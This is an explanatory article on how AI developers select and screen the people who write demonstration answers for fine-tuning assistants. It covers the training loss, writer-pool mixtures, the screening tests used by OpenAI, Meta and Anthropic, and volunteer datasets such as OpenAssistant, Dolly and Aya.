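# Choosing the People Who Write Example Answers for Training AI Assistants

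## What does a language model copy from the people who write its training examples?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on web pages, books and computer code gives the model broad knowledge and the ability to produce many kinds of writing, but it does not make the model answer questions. Developers add that behaviour later, partly by training the model to imitate example answers that people have written.

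Each such example, called a demonstration, pairs a prompt with an answer written by a person called a demonstrator. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints one from the set that OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The prompt defined "serendipity" and followed the definition with "Use the word in a sentence." The demonstrator wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." Given the same prompt, GPT-3, the base model underneath InstructGPT, produced three more definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same request. That is a plausible way to continue a page of vocabulary exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was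 text on a random webpage". InstructGPT restated the definition and then produced a long sentence about a woman called Lori who stumbles on a marketing job. It did the task, but its answer was not much like the demonstrator's one short sentence.

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is further training that raises the probability the model gives to the demonstrated answers. The second is preference training, in which people called raters compare or score the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Raters don't write answers themselves. InstructGPT used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. SFT on the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), just over 0.1% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. OpenAI's *Aligning language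 models to follow instructions* (2022) says the whole process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. This idea is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mainly teaches a format and a style.

Many demonstrators are contractors whom a developer hires through a freelancing site or data vendor, often after a screening test. Domain experts such as physicians, lawyers and programmers write answers that a layperson could not. Volunteers write for open projects such as OpenAssistant, which had more than 13,000 contributors according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Employees of the software firm Databricks wrote the roughly 15,000 examples in its Dolly dataset. Researchers sometimes write the answers themselves. Increasingly, another model writes them, and these answers are called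 synthetic demonstrations. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, was trained on the output of GPT-3.5.

### What the loss rewards

SFT works by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the demonstration. If $z$ is the prompt and the answer written out as one sequence of tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to token $z_t$ after all the earlier ones. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for tokens of the prompt, so the model learns to write like the person answering and not like the person asking. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, masked the prompts in this way when they trained Meta's Llama 2 chat models, although in their own examples one person had written both halves. With the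 prompt tokens gone, the sum equals $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the negative log-probability of the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$.

In the serendipity example, suppose "Running" is a single token and the model at first gives it a probability of 0.01. The token adds $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.7. "Meeting Margaret" would have worked as well as "Running into Margaret", but giving "Meeting" a higher probability does not reduce the loss. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target at each step as a distribution with probability 1 on the token the demonstrator used and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary.

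This formula has no term for quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) criticises the objective for not distinguishing important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. The objective also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including poor ones, and it ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among answers that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions and the training set contains only one. Models A and B both give that solution a probability of 0.6, but A gives the remaining 0.4 to the other correct solution, while B gives it to a wrong answer. Both have a loss of 0.51 on this example, although A is always right and B is wrong four times in ten. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) builds a formal counterexample on this pattern,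 in which minimising the loss selects the worse model.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that imitation is usually the wrong goal. A user with a mathematics question needs one correct solution, in any style. The standard guarantee for likelihood training assumes that the demonstrator belongs to a limited family of possible writers, which is a strong assumption about how particular people write. Joshi and colleagues assume only a limited family of possible standards of correctness. They prove that likelihood training can fail under that assumption, and that a different learning rule succeeds with a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the family's size. Their case is strongest for mathematics and code. The developer of an assistant often wants it to learn the writer's manner too, such as refusing without lecturing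 or pitching an explanation at the right level, but likelihood training copies the unwanted parts of a writer's style just as readily.

### From many writers to one model

A demonstrator pool is all the people whose demonstrations enter one training set, with the share that each contributed. If $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that writer $i$ would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then a model that fits the pool well approximates a mixture:

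$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x)$$

The weight $w_i(x)$ is writer $i$'s share of the examples for prompts like $x$. The ideal model matches the pool's distribution of answers because the training loss, averaged over many demonstrations, equals the cross-entropy between the pool's distribution and the model's, which is lowest when the two are the same. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to show that the ideal model is the plain average of its writers when they all contribute equally. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights depend on the prompt, which suits a real pool better, since lawyers write more of the legal answers.

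Suppose two people write all the demonstrations for requests for advice. Ana writes 60% of them and always opens by restating the question. Ben writes the other 40% and does so a quarter of the time. Together, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of their answers open with a restatement. A well-fitted model that samples tokens with exactly the probabilities it has learned (temperature 1) will also restate the question about 70% of the time. The average loss on this one choice is 0.61 at a rate of 70%, but 0.69 at 50% and 0.76 at 90%, so training moves the rate toward 70% from either side. The model's habits also depend on which prompts each person is assigned. If Ana wrote only a tenth of the answers about code and Ben wrote the rest, the model will restate about a third of coding questions, even though neither writer has changed any habit.

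The arithmetic would be the same if the 70% were answers that check a sum before giving it or answers that cite a law that does not exist, because the loss does not measure whether a habit is good. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard SFT also discards the identity of the person behind each label and treats all of them as equally reliable. Experiments on very small models in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) support this for facts. When consistent false answers made up 70% of a mix, the models gave the false answer the higher probability in 85% of test pairs. With an even split, their preference was close to chance.

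Abreu and colleagues tested the mixture description more directly. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave each simulated writer a partly wrong version of it, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model, on the writers' output. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as the writers, as the mixture description predicts. But at temperature 0, where the computer always takes the most probable token, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly even when it was trained on 100 writers who each had only a fifth of the facts right. This happened because the writers' errors were independent and scattered, while their correct answers matched.

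Low temperature thus amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the writers share the prompts equally, a model sampled at temperature 1 can never beat its best writer, but a majority vote sometimes can. In their chess experiments, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers connect with less diverse data. With style, however, the vote removes individual quirks and makes common habits more common. If the opening of an answer is a single choice, a habit that appears 70% of the time at temperature 1 appears 84% of the time at 0.5, and approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero.

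Real fine-tuning differs from this picture because there are few data and the model sees them repeatedly. Most prompts have one answer by one person, so the model has to infer the spread of possible answers from similar prompts. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) and *SED-SFT* (2026) both describe how the standard loss then narrows the model's output by concentrating probability on the demonstrated answer. Developers may accept this knowingly. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes, although the model's predictions of unseen demonstrations began to worsen after the first, because people preferred the results of the longer training. The 70% in the example is best taken as a baseline, and a real model's figure may be higher or lower.

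### What raters add

Demonstrators write answers, while raters choose between existing answers, nearly always written by a model. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, falls as the score of the preferred answer $y_w$ rises relative to that of the rejected answer $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Unlike SFT, this stage can make a habit less common even if the demonstrators share it. If raters dislike answers that restate the question, the rate of restating can drop well below 70% without any new demonstrations.

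Preference training can also help a model outperform the people it imitated. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model with preference training to the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These results do not show that a rater is more valuable than a careful writer, because the human summaries came from the people who had written the posts, not from hired demonstrators, and some of the gain came from the model's summaries being longer.

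The demonstrators' influence also outlasts SFT. In the InstructGPT project most of the answers that raters ranked came from models fresh from SFT, so the demonstrators had largely set the menu. The final stage then held the assistant near that starting point. The quantity it maximised was, in its basic form,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

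where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after imitation, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ the model in preference training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. An answer that the demonstrators made improbable has to score much better before the assistant will favour it.

### Four routes of influence

Human taste reaches the assistant in four ways, which the mixture formula helps to separate. Each writer's text, $p_i$, has its own vocabulary, length, mistakes and opinions. Written instructions shift every $p_i$ in the same direction, because all the writers work from one guide. Reviewers replace the writer's words with their own when they edit, and change the weights $w_i$ when they reject examples. Raters' choices affect the model after the mixture has formed.

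Ouyang and colleagues wrote the guide that their contractors followed and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They concluded that InstructGPT reflected the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. According to OpenAI's own account, informal conversation and direct feedback on particular examples also guided the contractors. A trait that every demonstrator shows may therefore come from the researchers' guidance rather than from the demonstrators themselves.

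A habit that seems copied from the example writers may come from another part of training. InstructGPT's hedging may be an example. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the assistant replied that nobody could accurately predict it, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that raters, who were instructed to reward epistemic humility, favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned the pattern. Researchers can check for the raters' effect by comparing the model before and after preference training, and for the reviewers' effect by comparing drafts with the accepted versions. To separate the writers' effect from that of their instructions, they need an experiment in which the same people write under different guides. Ouyang and colleagues did not run one, and left the effect of different instructions for further study.

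## How do developers test who may write demonstrations?

Developers first decide whom to admit to the demonstrator pool. Rejecting a candidate sets that person's weight in the mixture formula to zero. OpenAI and Meta described their tests in appendices to the InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers, which are still the fullest accounts from any developer of a leading assistant. Anthropic vetted its workers much more loosely and explained why.

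### OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. The same people wrote demonstrations, ranked model outputs and did the main evaluations, so the screening covered judging as well as writing. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political.

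OpenAI assessed candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged the sensitive items in a set of prompts and completions that the researchers had already labelled. They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to assemble a team that could together recognise sensitive content in many areas.

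The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results.

A figure of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would match. If half the items are sensitive, a coin toss agrees with the researchers half the time. If only one in ten is sensitive, a candidate who flags nothing scores 90%. Ouyang and colleagues state only that some of the items were sensitive. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

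$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. With two equally common labels, 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. *D2VBench* (2026), a set of test questions about value dilemmas, used a stricter standard. After a document check and a closed-book exam, its raters had to reach a kappa above 0.75 with the experts on 50 trial items. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreeing more than 87.5% of the time.

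OpenAI's screening was not much like the daily work of writing demonstrations. Only about 0.9% of the prompts in the demonstration set were labeled "sensitive", compared with 6.9% of those in the ranking set, although the contractors did not label every prompt for every property. Most demonstrations were also short. For prompts that the contractors had written themselves, half the answers had 18 tokens or fewer. Testing candidates on the rare, difficult prompts is defensible, because a clumsy answer does most harm there and someone who can handle them can probably handle simple ones too. But none of the four criteria directly measured whether a candidate gets facts right.

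Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with people doing the work full-time, and they gave recruits an onboarding course. If 40 people share the writing equally, each supplies 2.5% of the examples, so one unsuitable hire affects the model far more than in a pool of thousands. But researchers who read the work of 40 people and talk to them have a good chance of noticing one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that such a small group could not represent everyone who would use the model.

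### Llama 2's four tests

Meta relied more on formal examinations. Touvron and colleagues describe four:

1. A language test of about 50 minutes had timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first section to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two.
2. A test of 42 questions covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and included two writing exercises. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
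3. In a test of 31 questions, candidates graded answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. They had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26.
4. In a writing test, candidates chose at least 6 of 18 prompts and wrote responses. Meta's staff judged whether each response was ready for use in training, and candidates needed an average above 4.

Meta thus examined candidates' writing three times, and OpenAI once. Meta's last test comes closest to the job, but candidates choose their own prompts. Someone who writes well about travel and badly about statistics can avoid statistics, whereas a working demonstrator may have to answer any prompt. Averaging also hides occasional failures. If the scale runs to 5, as it did in the second test, five perfect answers and one scored 1 still average 4.3. The unusable sixth answer would enter the training set unless a reviewer caught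 it.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about this stage of training, points out that Meta does not report how many people took the tests or how many passed. So outsiders cannot tell whether the tests turned away most candidates or hardly any.

### How well does a pass mark separate candidates?

Some of this can be worked out from the pass marks alone. On the 31-question test, "more than 26" means at least 27, or 87%. Suppose a candidate would agree with Meta's team on a fraction $q$ of all the questions of this kind that the team might ask. If the result on each question is independent of the others, the chance of passing is

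$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=27}^{31} \binom{31}{k} q^k (1-q)^{31-k}$$

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 75% | 8% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 98% |

The test is good at telling a candidate at 75% from one at 95%, but much worse at separating candidates who are closer together. Nearly a quarter of candidates at 80% pass, as do about half of those at 85%, while about a fifth of those at 90% fail.

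How much this matters depends on who applies. If half the applicants are at 80% and half at 90%, about 22% of those who pass come from the weaker group. If three-quarters are at 80% and the rest at 90%, that share rises to 46% with the same questions and pass mark. A vendor that sends better candidates may therefore improve the final pool as much as a harder test would.

A longer test would better separate candidates who agree with Meta 80% of the time from those who agree 90% of the time. With 124 questions and the same percentage needed to pass, about 3% of the first group would pass, compared with 89% of the second. Requiring candidates to pass two tests has a similar effect. If 40 of the 42 questions in Meta's second test measured agreement, and candidates agree with Meta equally often on both tests, a candidate at 80% has about a 14% chance of passing both, compared with 79% for one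 at 90%. These gaps are smaller if the questions are not independent. A person who has misunderstood one rule about medical advice may miss every question on that rule, so a test of 31 questions can be only as informative as a much shorter one.

Many screening tests are even shorter. *SafeTutors* (2026), a project that tests AI tutors, gave its raters ten items with a pass mark of about eight, and 24 of 33 crowdworkers passed. If the pass mark is exactly eight, a candidate who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. Someone guessing between two options has only about a 5% chance. A test like this removes people who are guessing or haven't read the instructions, but it can't rank the rest.

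Unless Meta was willing to fail nearly everyone, its pass mark implies that its questions were clearer than typical comparisons between model outputs. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time when comparing summaries in the earlier project by Stiennon and colleagues. A candidate who agreed with Meta's team at that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing. Meta collected the reference answers from several team members but does not explain how it settled their disagreements. If it kept only the questions on which they agreed, the test measured how candidates handle clear cases and gave little evidence of how they handle close ones.

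### Skill or likeness to the researchers?

An agreement rate measures how often a candidate gives the same answer as the researchers. That is a measure of skill only so far as the researchers are right. Suppose that every question has two options and one correct answer, and that the researchers' answer key is correct 90% of the time. Consider three candidates:

- Dana is always right. She agrees with the key 90% of the time, and has an 81% chance of passing the 31-question test.
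- Emil is right 90% of the time, but his mistakes are unrelated to the researchers'. He agrees with the key on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, and has a 32% chance of passing.
- Farah is also right 90% of the time, and makes exactly the researchers' mistakes. She always passes.

Emil and Farah are equally accurate, and Dana is more accurate than either, but the test favours Farah. It also makes the pool's mistakes more alike, which is a drawback because low-temperature sampling corrects writers' errors best when different writers make different errors. Better answer keys reduce the problem for facts, grammar and arithmetic, but they can't remove it for questions such as how blunt a refusal should be, where there may be no correct answer apart from what the developer wants.

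For those questions, the developer may want people who judge as the researchers do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper mainly about raters, distinguishes three jobs a developer might give them. Under "extension", they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under "evidence", they supply information the designers lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", they have a right to decide because they represent the public. A test of agreement with the researchers suits the first job. Whether it suits the second depends on whether the researchers know the answers better than the candidates do. It defeats the third, because a developer who removes people for disagreeing can't then claim that the rest speak for the public.

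Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, partly because the researchers chose contractors who agreed with them, but also finds an inconsistency in their test. Asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they can recognise makes sense if the candidates know things the researchers don't. But a candidate who flags a slur the researchers missed loses a mark on the agreement exercise, just like a candidate who flags something harmless.

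The inconsistency is less serious than it sounds, because one demonstration can depend on both the developer's policy on when to refuse and the writer's knowledge of which words insult which people. Coyne recommends separating such questions and treating each differently. For a screening test, that would mean marking grammar and facts against a checked key, policy questions against the developer's guide, and questions about a particular group against answers from people who know that group well.

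A cheaper remedy is to ask candidates for their reasons. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project that evaluates Russian-language models, required its raters to reach a match of 0.7 with supervisors' reference answers. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, a supervisor read the candidate's comment to see how serious the difference was. Reading the comment lets a supervisor tell a careless mistake from a defensible disagreement, which is impossible from the score alone.

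### Why Anthropic did not filter by agreement

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did not use an agreement test in its best-known early project. The workers wrote the user's side of a conversation and, at each turn, chose between two model replies; they did not write demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) say they guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies better. They therefore checked samples of the workers' writing, which was easier than checking their choices.

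Anthropic selected its workers after they had started the work. It invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and looked closely only at the most productive. Roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data at that point. The researchers read their conversations for sophistication and variety, and listed the people they wanted to keep working with. Later recruits from Upwork received similarly light vetting, and the researchers banned a few workers whose data were very poor. The researchers had also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce. Spot checks suggested that the quality was much lower, but the researchers did not study this systematically.

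Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set they had checked more intensively. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so Coyne classes the project under evidence. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples, average agreement was only about 63%, and chance alone would give 50%. They called this poor compared with OpenAI's projects.

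The low figure does not clearly count against the method. Sampling error on 320 examples is about three percentage points, too small to explain a ten-point gap. But the replies in Anthropic's pairs may have been closer in quality than those in OpenAI's, and the researchers suspected that the 320 examples were unrepresentative. The choices of Anthropic's largest reward model, which was trained on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' own did. The model also picked the better reply in 86% of cases on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which another team had reported an average human score of 75%. These results would be expected if many of the workers' errors were random and cancelled out in training.

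Errors that most of the workers share do not cancel out. The workers often preferred replies containing broken web links, and Bai and colleagues had not expected them to check facts. In its three most confident errors on the separate test, the reward model scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written these polished answers themselves, and they offered another possible explanation, that the model's training data contained nothing like them. Even so, people whom a developer selects for fluent writing may plausibly overvalue it.

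Spot checks of writing might work better for choosing demonstrators than for choosing raters, because demonstrators are hired to write. Bai and colleagues did not test this. They trained their assistant without supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, so their results do not show what kind of demonstrations their chosen workers would have written.

### Did screening make a difference?

OpenAI ran the closest thing to a test of screening. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them a screening test. This group only compared finished outputs, and OpenAI used none of their work for training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did. They also agreed with each other more often, on 77.3% of comparisons (± 1.3 points) versus 72.6% (± 1.5 points) for the screened group.

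Ouyang and colleagues ran this comparison to see whether InstructGPT would please people who had not trained it, and on that question the result is encouraging. It does not support the idea that screening produces a more unanimous team. OpenAI had selected people for noticing sensitive text and for covering many areas between them, not for agreeing with one another, and a team that notices more may well disagree more. The screening test had measured agreement with the researchers, and the figures do not show how often the unscreened group agreed with them.

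Ouyang and colleagues divided their screened contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time, and tested the models on the fifth group's choices. The models predicted these choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices had been in the training data. The small gap suggests that the models had not merely learned particular individuals' tastes. But because all the contractors had passed the same screening, the experiment could not detect a taste that the screening had selected for.

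Neither experiment involved demonstrations from unscreened people. Two people who agree about which of two answers is better may still write very different answers themselves. To measure the effect of screening, a developer would need to give the same prompts and guide to a screened and an unscreened group, train a model on each group's answers and compare the results. Until someone does, the case for screening demonstrators rests mostly on common sense. That case is stronger for writing tests than for tests of agreement, because writing tests sample the work that the model will copy.

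### How little developers now disclose

OpenAI's and Meta's appendices describe models that are now several generations old. Chalkidis examined public documents up to 2025 for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), looking among other things at how each developer hired, selected and prepared its workers. Nearly all the detail came from the papers of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards and Meta's after Llama 2 added nothing on the subject, and the Gemma and Qwen documents contained nothing on it. Google's first Gemini report said that the company paid attention to diversity in some data work and followed its own best practices, but described no screening. For Claude 3, Anthropic wrote that it "works with several data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers.

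Commercial secrecy is one possible reason developers disclose little about hiring. Chalkidis puts more weight on others: developers now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and rely increasingly on data from models. This silence could therefore mean that a developer employs fewer demonstrators, leaves screening to its vendors, or prefers not to tell competitors how it hires.

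Other evidence points to a general decline in openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including some on human-generated data and the instructions given to the people who produce it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. But the scores of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all fell, and Meta's roughly halved.

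Legislation has not led developers to explain how they choose writers. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a 2024 California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data from January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and found only general categories, such as public information, synthetic data and data from users or human evaluators. Neither company named a specific dataset. The law asks for a "high-level summary", which a company can provide without explaining how it chose its writers.

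Academic researchers disclose more, though unevenly. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Most of these tasks probably involved labelling or rating rather than writing demonstrations. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks and the workers' expertise for 86.5%, but their language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that a step may have taken place even if a paper doesn't describe it. The same is true of companies, which may test demonstrators more rigorously today than OpenAI did in 2022, but outsiders cannot check this from their publications.

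## What do unpaid volunteers and company employees contribute?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the work of about 40 contractors it had first tested. Three later projects drew on thousands of people and accepted almost anyone willing to write. OpenAssistant, an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). Databricks had its own employees write Dolly, a set of 15,015 prompts and answers in English. Cohere, an AI developer, organised Aya, for which 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, *Aya Dataset*, 2024).

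OpenAssistant's message total includes both sides of each conversation. Only 69,614 of the messages are replies by the assistant, the part that SFT teaches a model to imitate, and a model wrote 8,576 of the messages. The project stored each conversation as a tree, with an opening prompt at the root and alternative replies as branches. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 (78%) contain only an unanswered opening prompt. Volunteers liked writing these prompts so much that the project used a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Answering took more thought and often outside research, but many volunteers called it the most enjoyable task.

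### OpenAssistant's substitute for an entrance test

OpenAssistant gave each volunteer one small task at a time, such as writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant, continuing the conversation as the user, labeling someone else's message, or ranking several replies. Volunteers could choose a type of task or take one the software picked at random, weighted towards the types the project needed most. Someone who left after ten minutes had still completed usable work, and a different person could write the next message.

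Once the lottery had selected a prompt, several volunteers checked whether it was suitable (three, under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list). If it passed, another volunteer wrote an answer. Others then marked whether the answer was spam, noted any breach of the guidelines, and rated qualities such as politeness and creativity on five-point scales. If several people flagged a message as spam, the software removed it automatically. Other breaches, such as hate speech or personal information, went to a human moderator. When a prompt had two or more answers, several volunteers ranked them independently. The software merged the rankings by accepting the strongest majority preferences first and skipping any that contradicted those already accepted.

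People earned some points immediately for writing an answer, but a large part depended on how others later judged it. They gained more points if others accepted the answer and ranked it highly, and could lose points if others flagged it as spam or voted it down. Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards showed the totals.

OpenAI and Meta judged candidates on a few sample answers, while OpenAssistant's volunteers judged each other's work after it had begun. The volunteers could judge everything a person wrote, including answers to difficult prompts, but they had to read bad work that an entrance test might have kept out. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to research whether an answer was accurate and skip it if they could not tell. Otherwise, a well-written but wrong answer could earn as many points as a correct one.

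The project had few moderators, so it gave them a second leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Moderators could use it to examine a user's whole record instead of waiting for complaints about single messages. They could delete one message or everything a user had written. Deleting a message also removed every reply beneath it, including good ones.

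Kilcher and colleagues checked the results with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. In a sample of 74,781 messages, the 3,422 that volunteers or moderators had removed had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for the rest. The system evidently caught some abuse, but this test doesn't measure whether it caught factual errors. In a survey of 270 volunteers, 59% agreed that the messages they had rated were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed.

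### Why a headcount overstates diversity

Using more than 13,500 volunteers instead of 40 contractors does not guarantee that the data will reflect a far more varied group. Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of "power users" had contributed a significant proportion of the data, and they warned that these people's interests and values would be overrepresented.

Suppose 100 people write 1,000 answers. Five of them write 160 each, and the other 95 write the remaining 200, or about two each. If three of those five end every answer by offering further help and nobody else does, the offer appears in 48% of the answers even though only 3% of the writers make it. A model that fits these answers well will learn to make the offer at a rate near 48%.

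A single figure can describe this concentration. If $w_i$ is writer $i$'s share of the answers, the effective number of writers is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The sum is the chance that two answers drawn at random (putting the first back before drawing the second) come from the same person. If 100 people contribute equally, the chance is 1% and the effective number is 100. In the example, the chance is 12.8% and the effective number is 7.8, so the pool is as concentrated as one in which about eight people contribute equally.

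In Aya, the headcount for the whole project can be far larger than the effective number of writers for someone using the model in one language. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything, so the effective number there cannot exceed five. One person wrote all the Zulu examples, and one person wrote all the Sindhi examples. For a prompt in Sindhi, the weight $w_i(x)$ in the mixture formula is therefore 1 for that volunteer and 0 for the other 2,996 people. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of individual writers has a disproportionate influence in such languages. English had the most contributors, 130, but it was a second language for 95 of them.

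The amount of text was just as uneven, with 14,597 examples in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. The organisers set no quotas, and most people did not stay long. Contributors were active on five days on average, usually soon after joining, while a small group kept contributing for much of the year.

Outsiders cannot calculate the effective number for Dolly, because Databricks credits "thousands" of employees and each record in its file lists the category, instruction, input and output, but not the author. If all of the company's roughly 5,000 employees had contributed equally, each would have written about three examples. Equal participation is unlikely, because Databricks ran the project as a contest with prizes for the top 20 contributors.

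Surveys of who took part have the same weakness, because they count people and not answers. Of the first 226 people to answer OpenAssistant's survey, 201 were men and 10 were women. Kilcher and colleagues later put the male share at 89.1% and the median age at 26. They had advertised the survey in English on the project's Discord chat server, and the final 270 respondents were 2% of the volunteers. The true proportion of men could be somewhat different, and their share of the text could differ even more. Aya has better evidence about its membership because it asked people for these details when they registered. 68.1% said they were male and 28.5% female, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. These figures don't show who wrote the answers either, because people could register without writing any.

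Databricks' staff were spread across about 40 countries, but they all worked for one technology company. Ali Ghodsi, its chief executive, acknowledged the bias in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). He said that most of the employees were men and that there were "very few doctors, very few musicians". He thought the data could still suit business uses. That is reasonable for summarising a support ticket, but less so for answering a patient's question.

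### What earned points and prizes

Databricks needed human writers because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build a competitor. The first version of Dolly had been trained on such output, taken from the data behind Stanford's Alpaca. Customers most often asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, Ghodsi said in SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023), and they could not. The company therefore set out to collect about as many demonstrations from its staff as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

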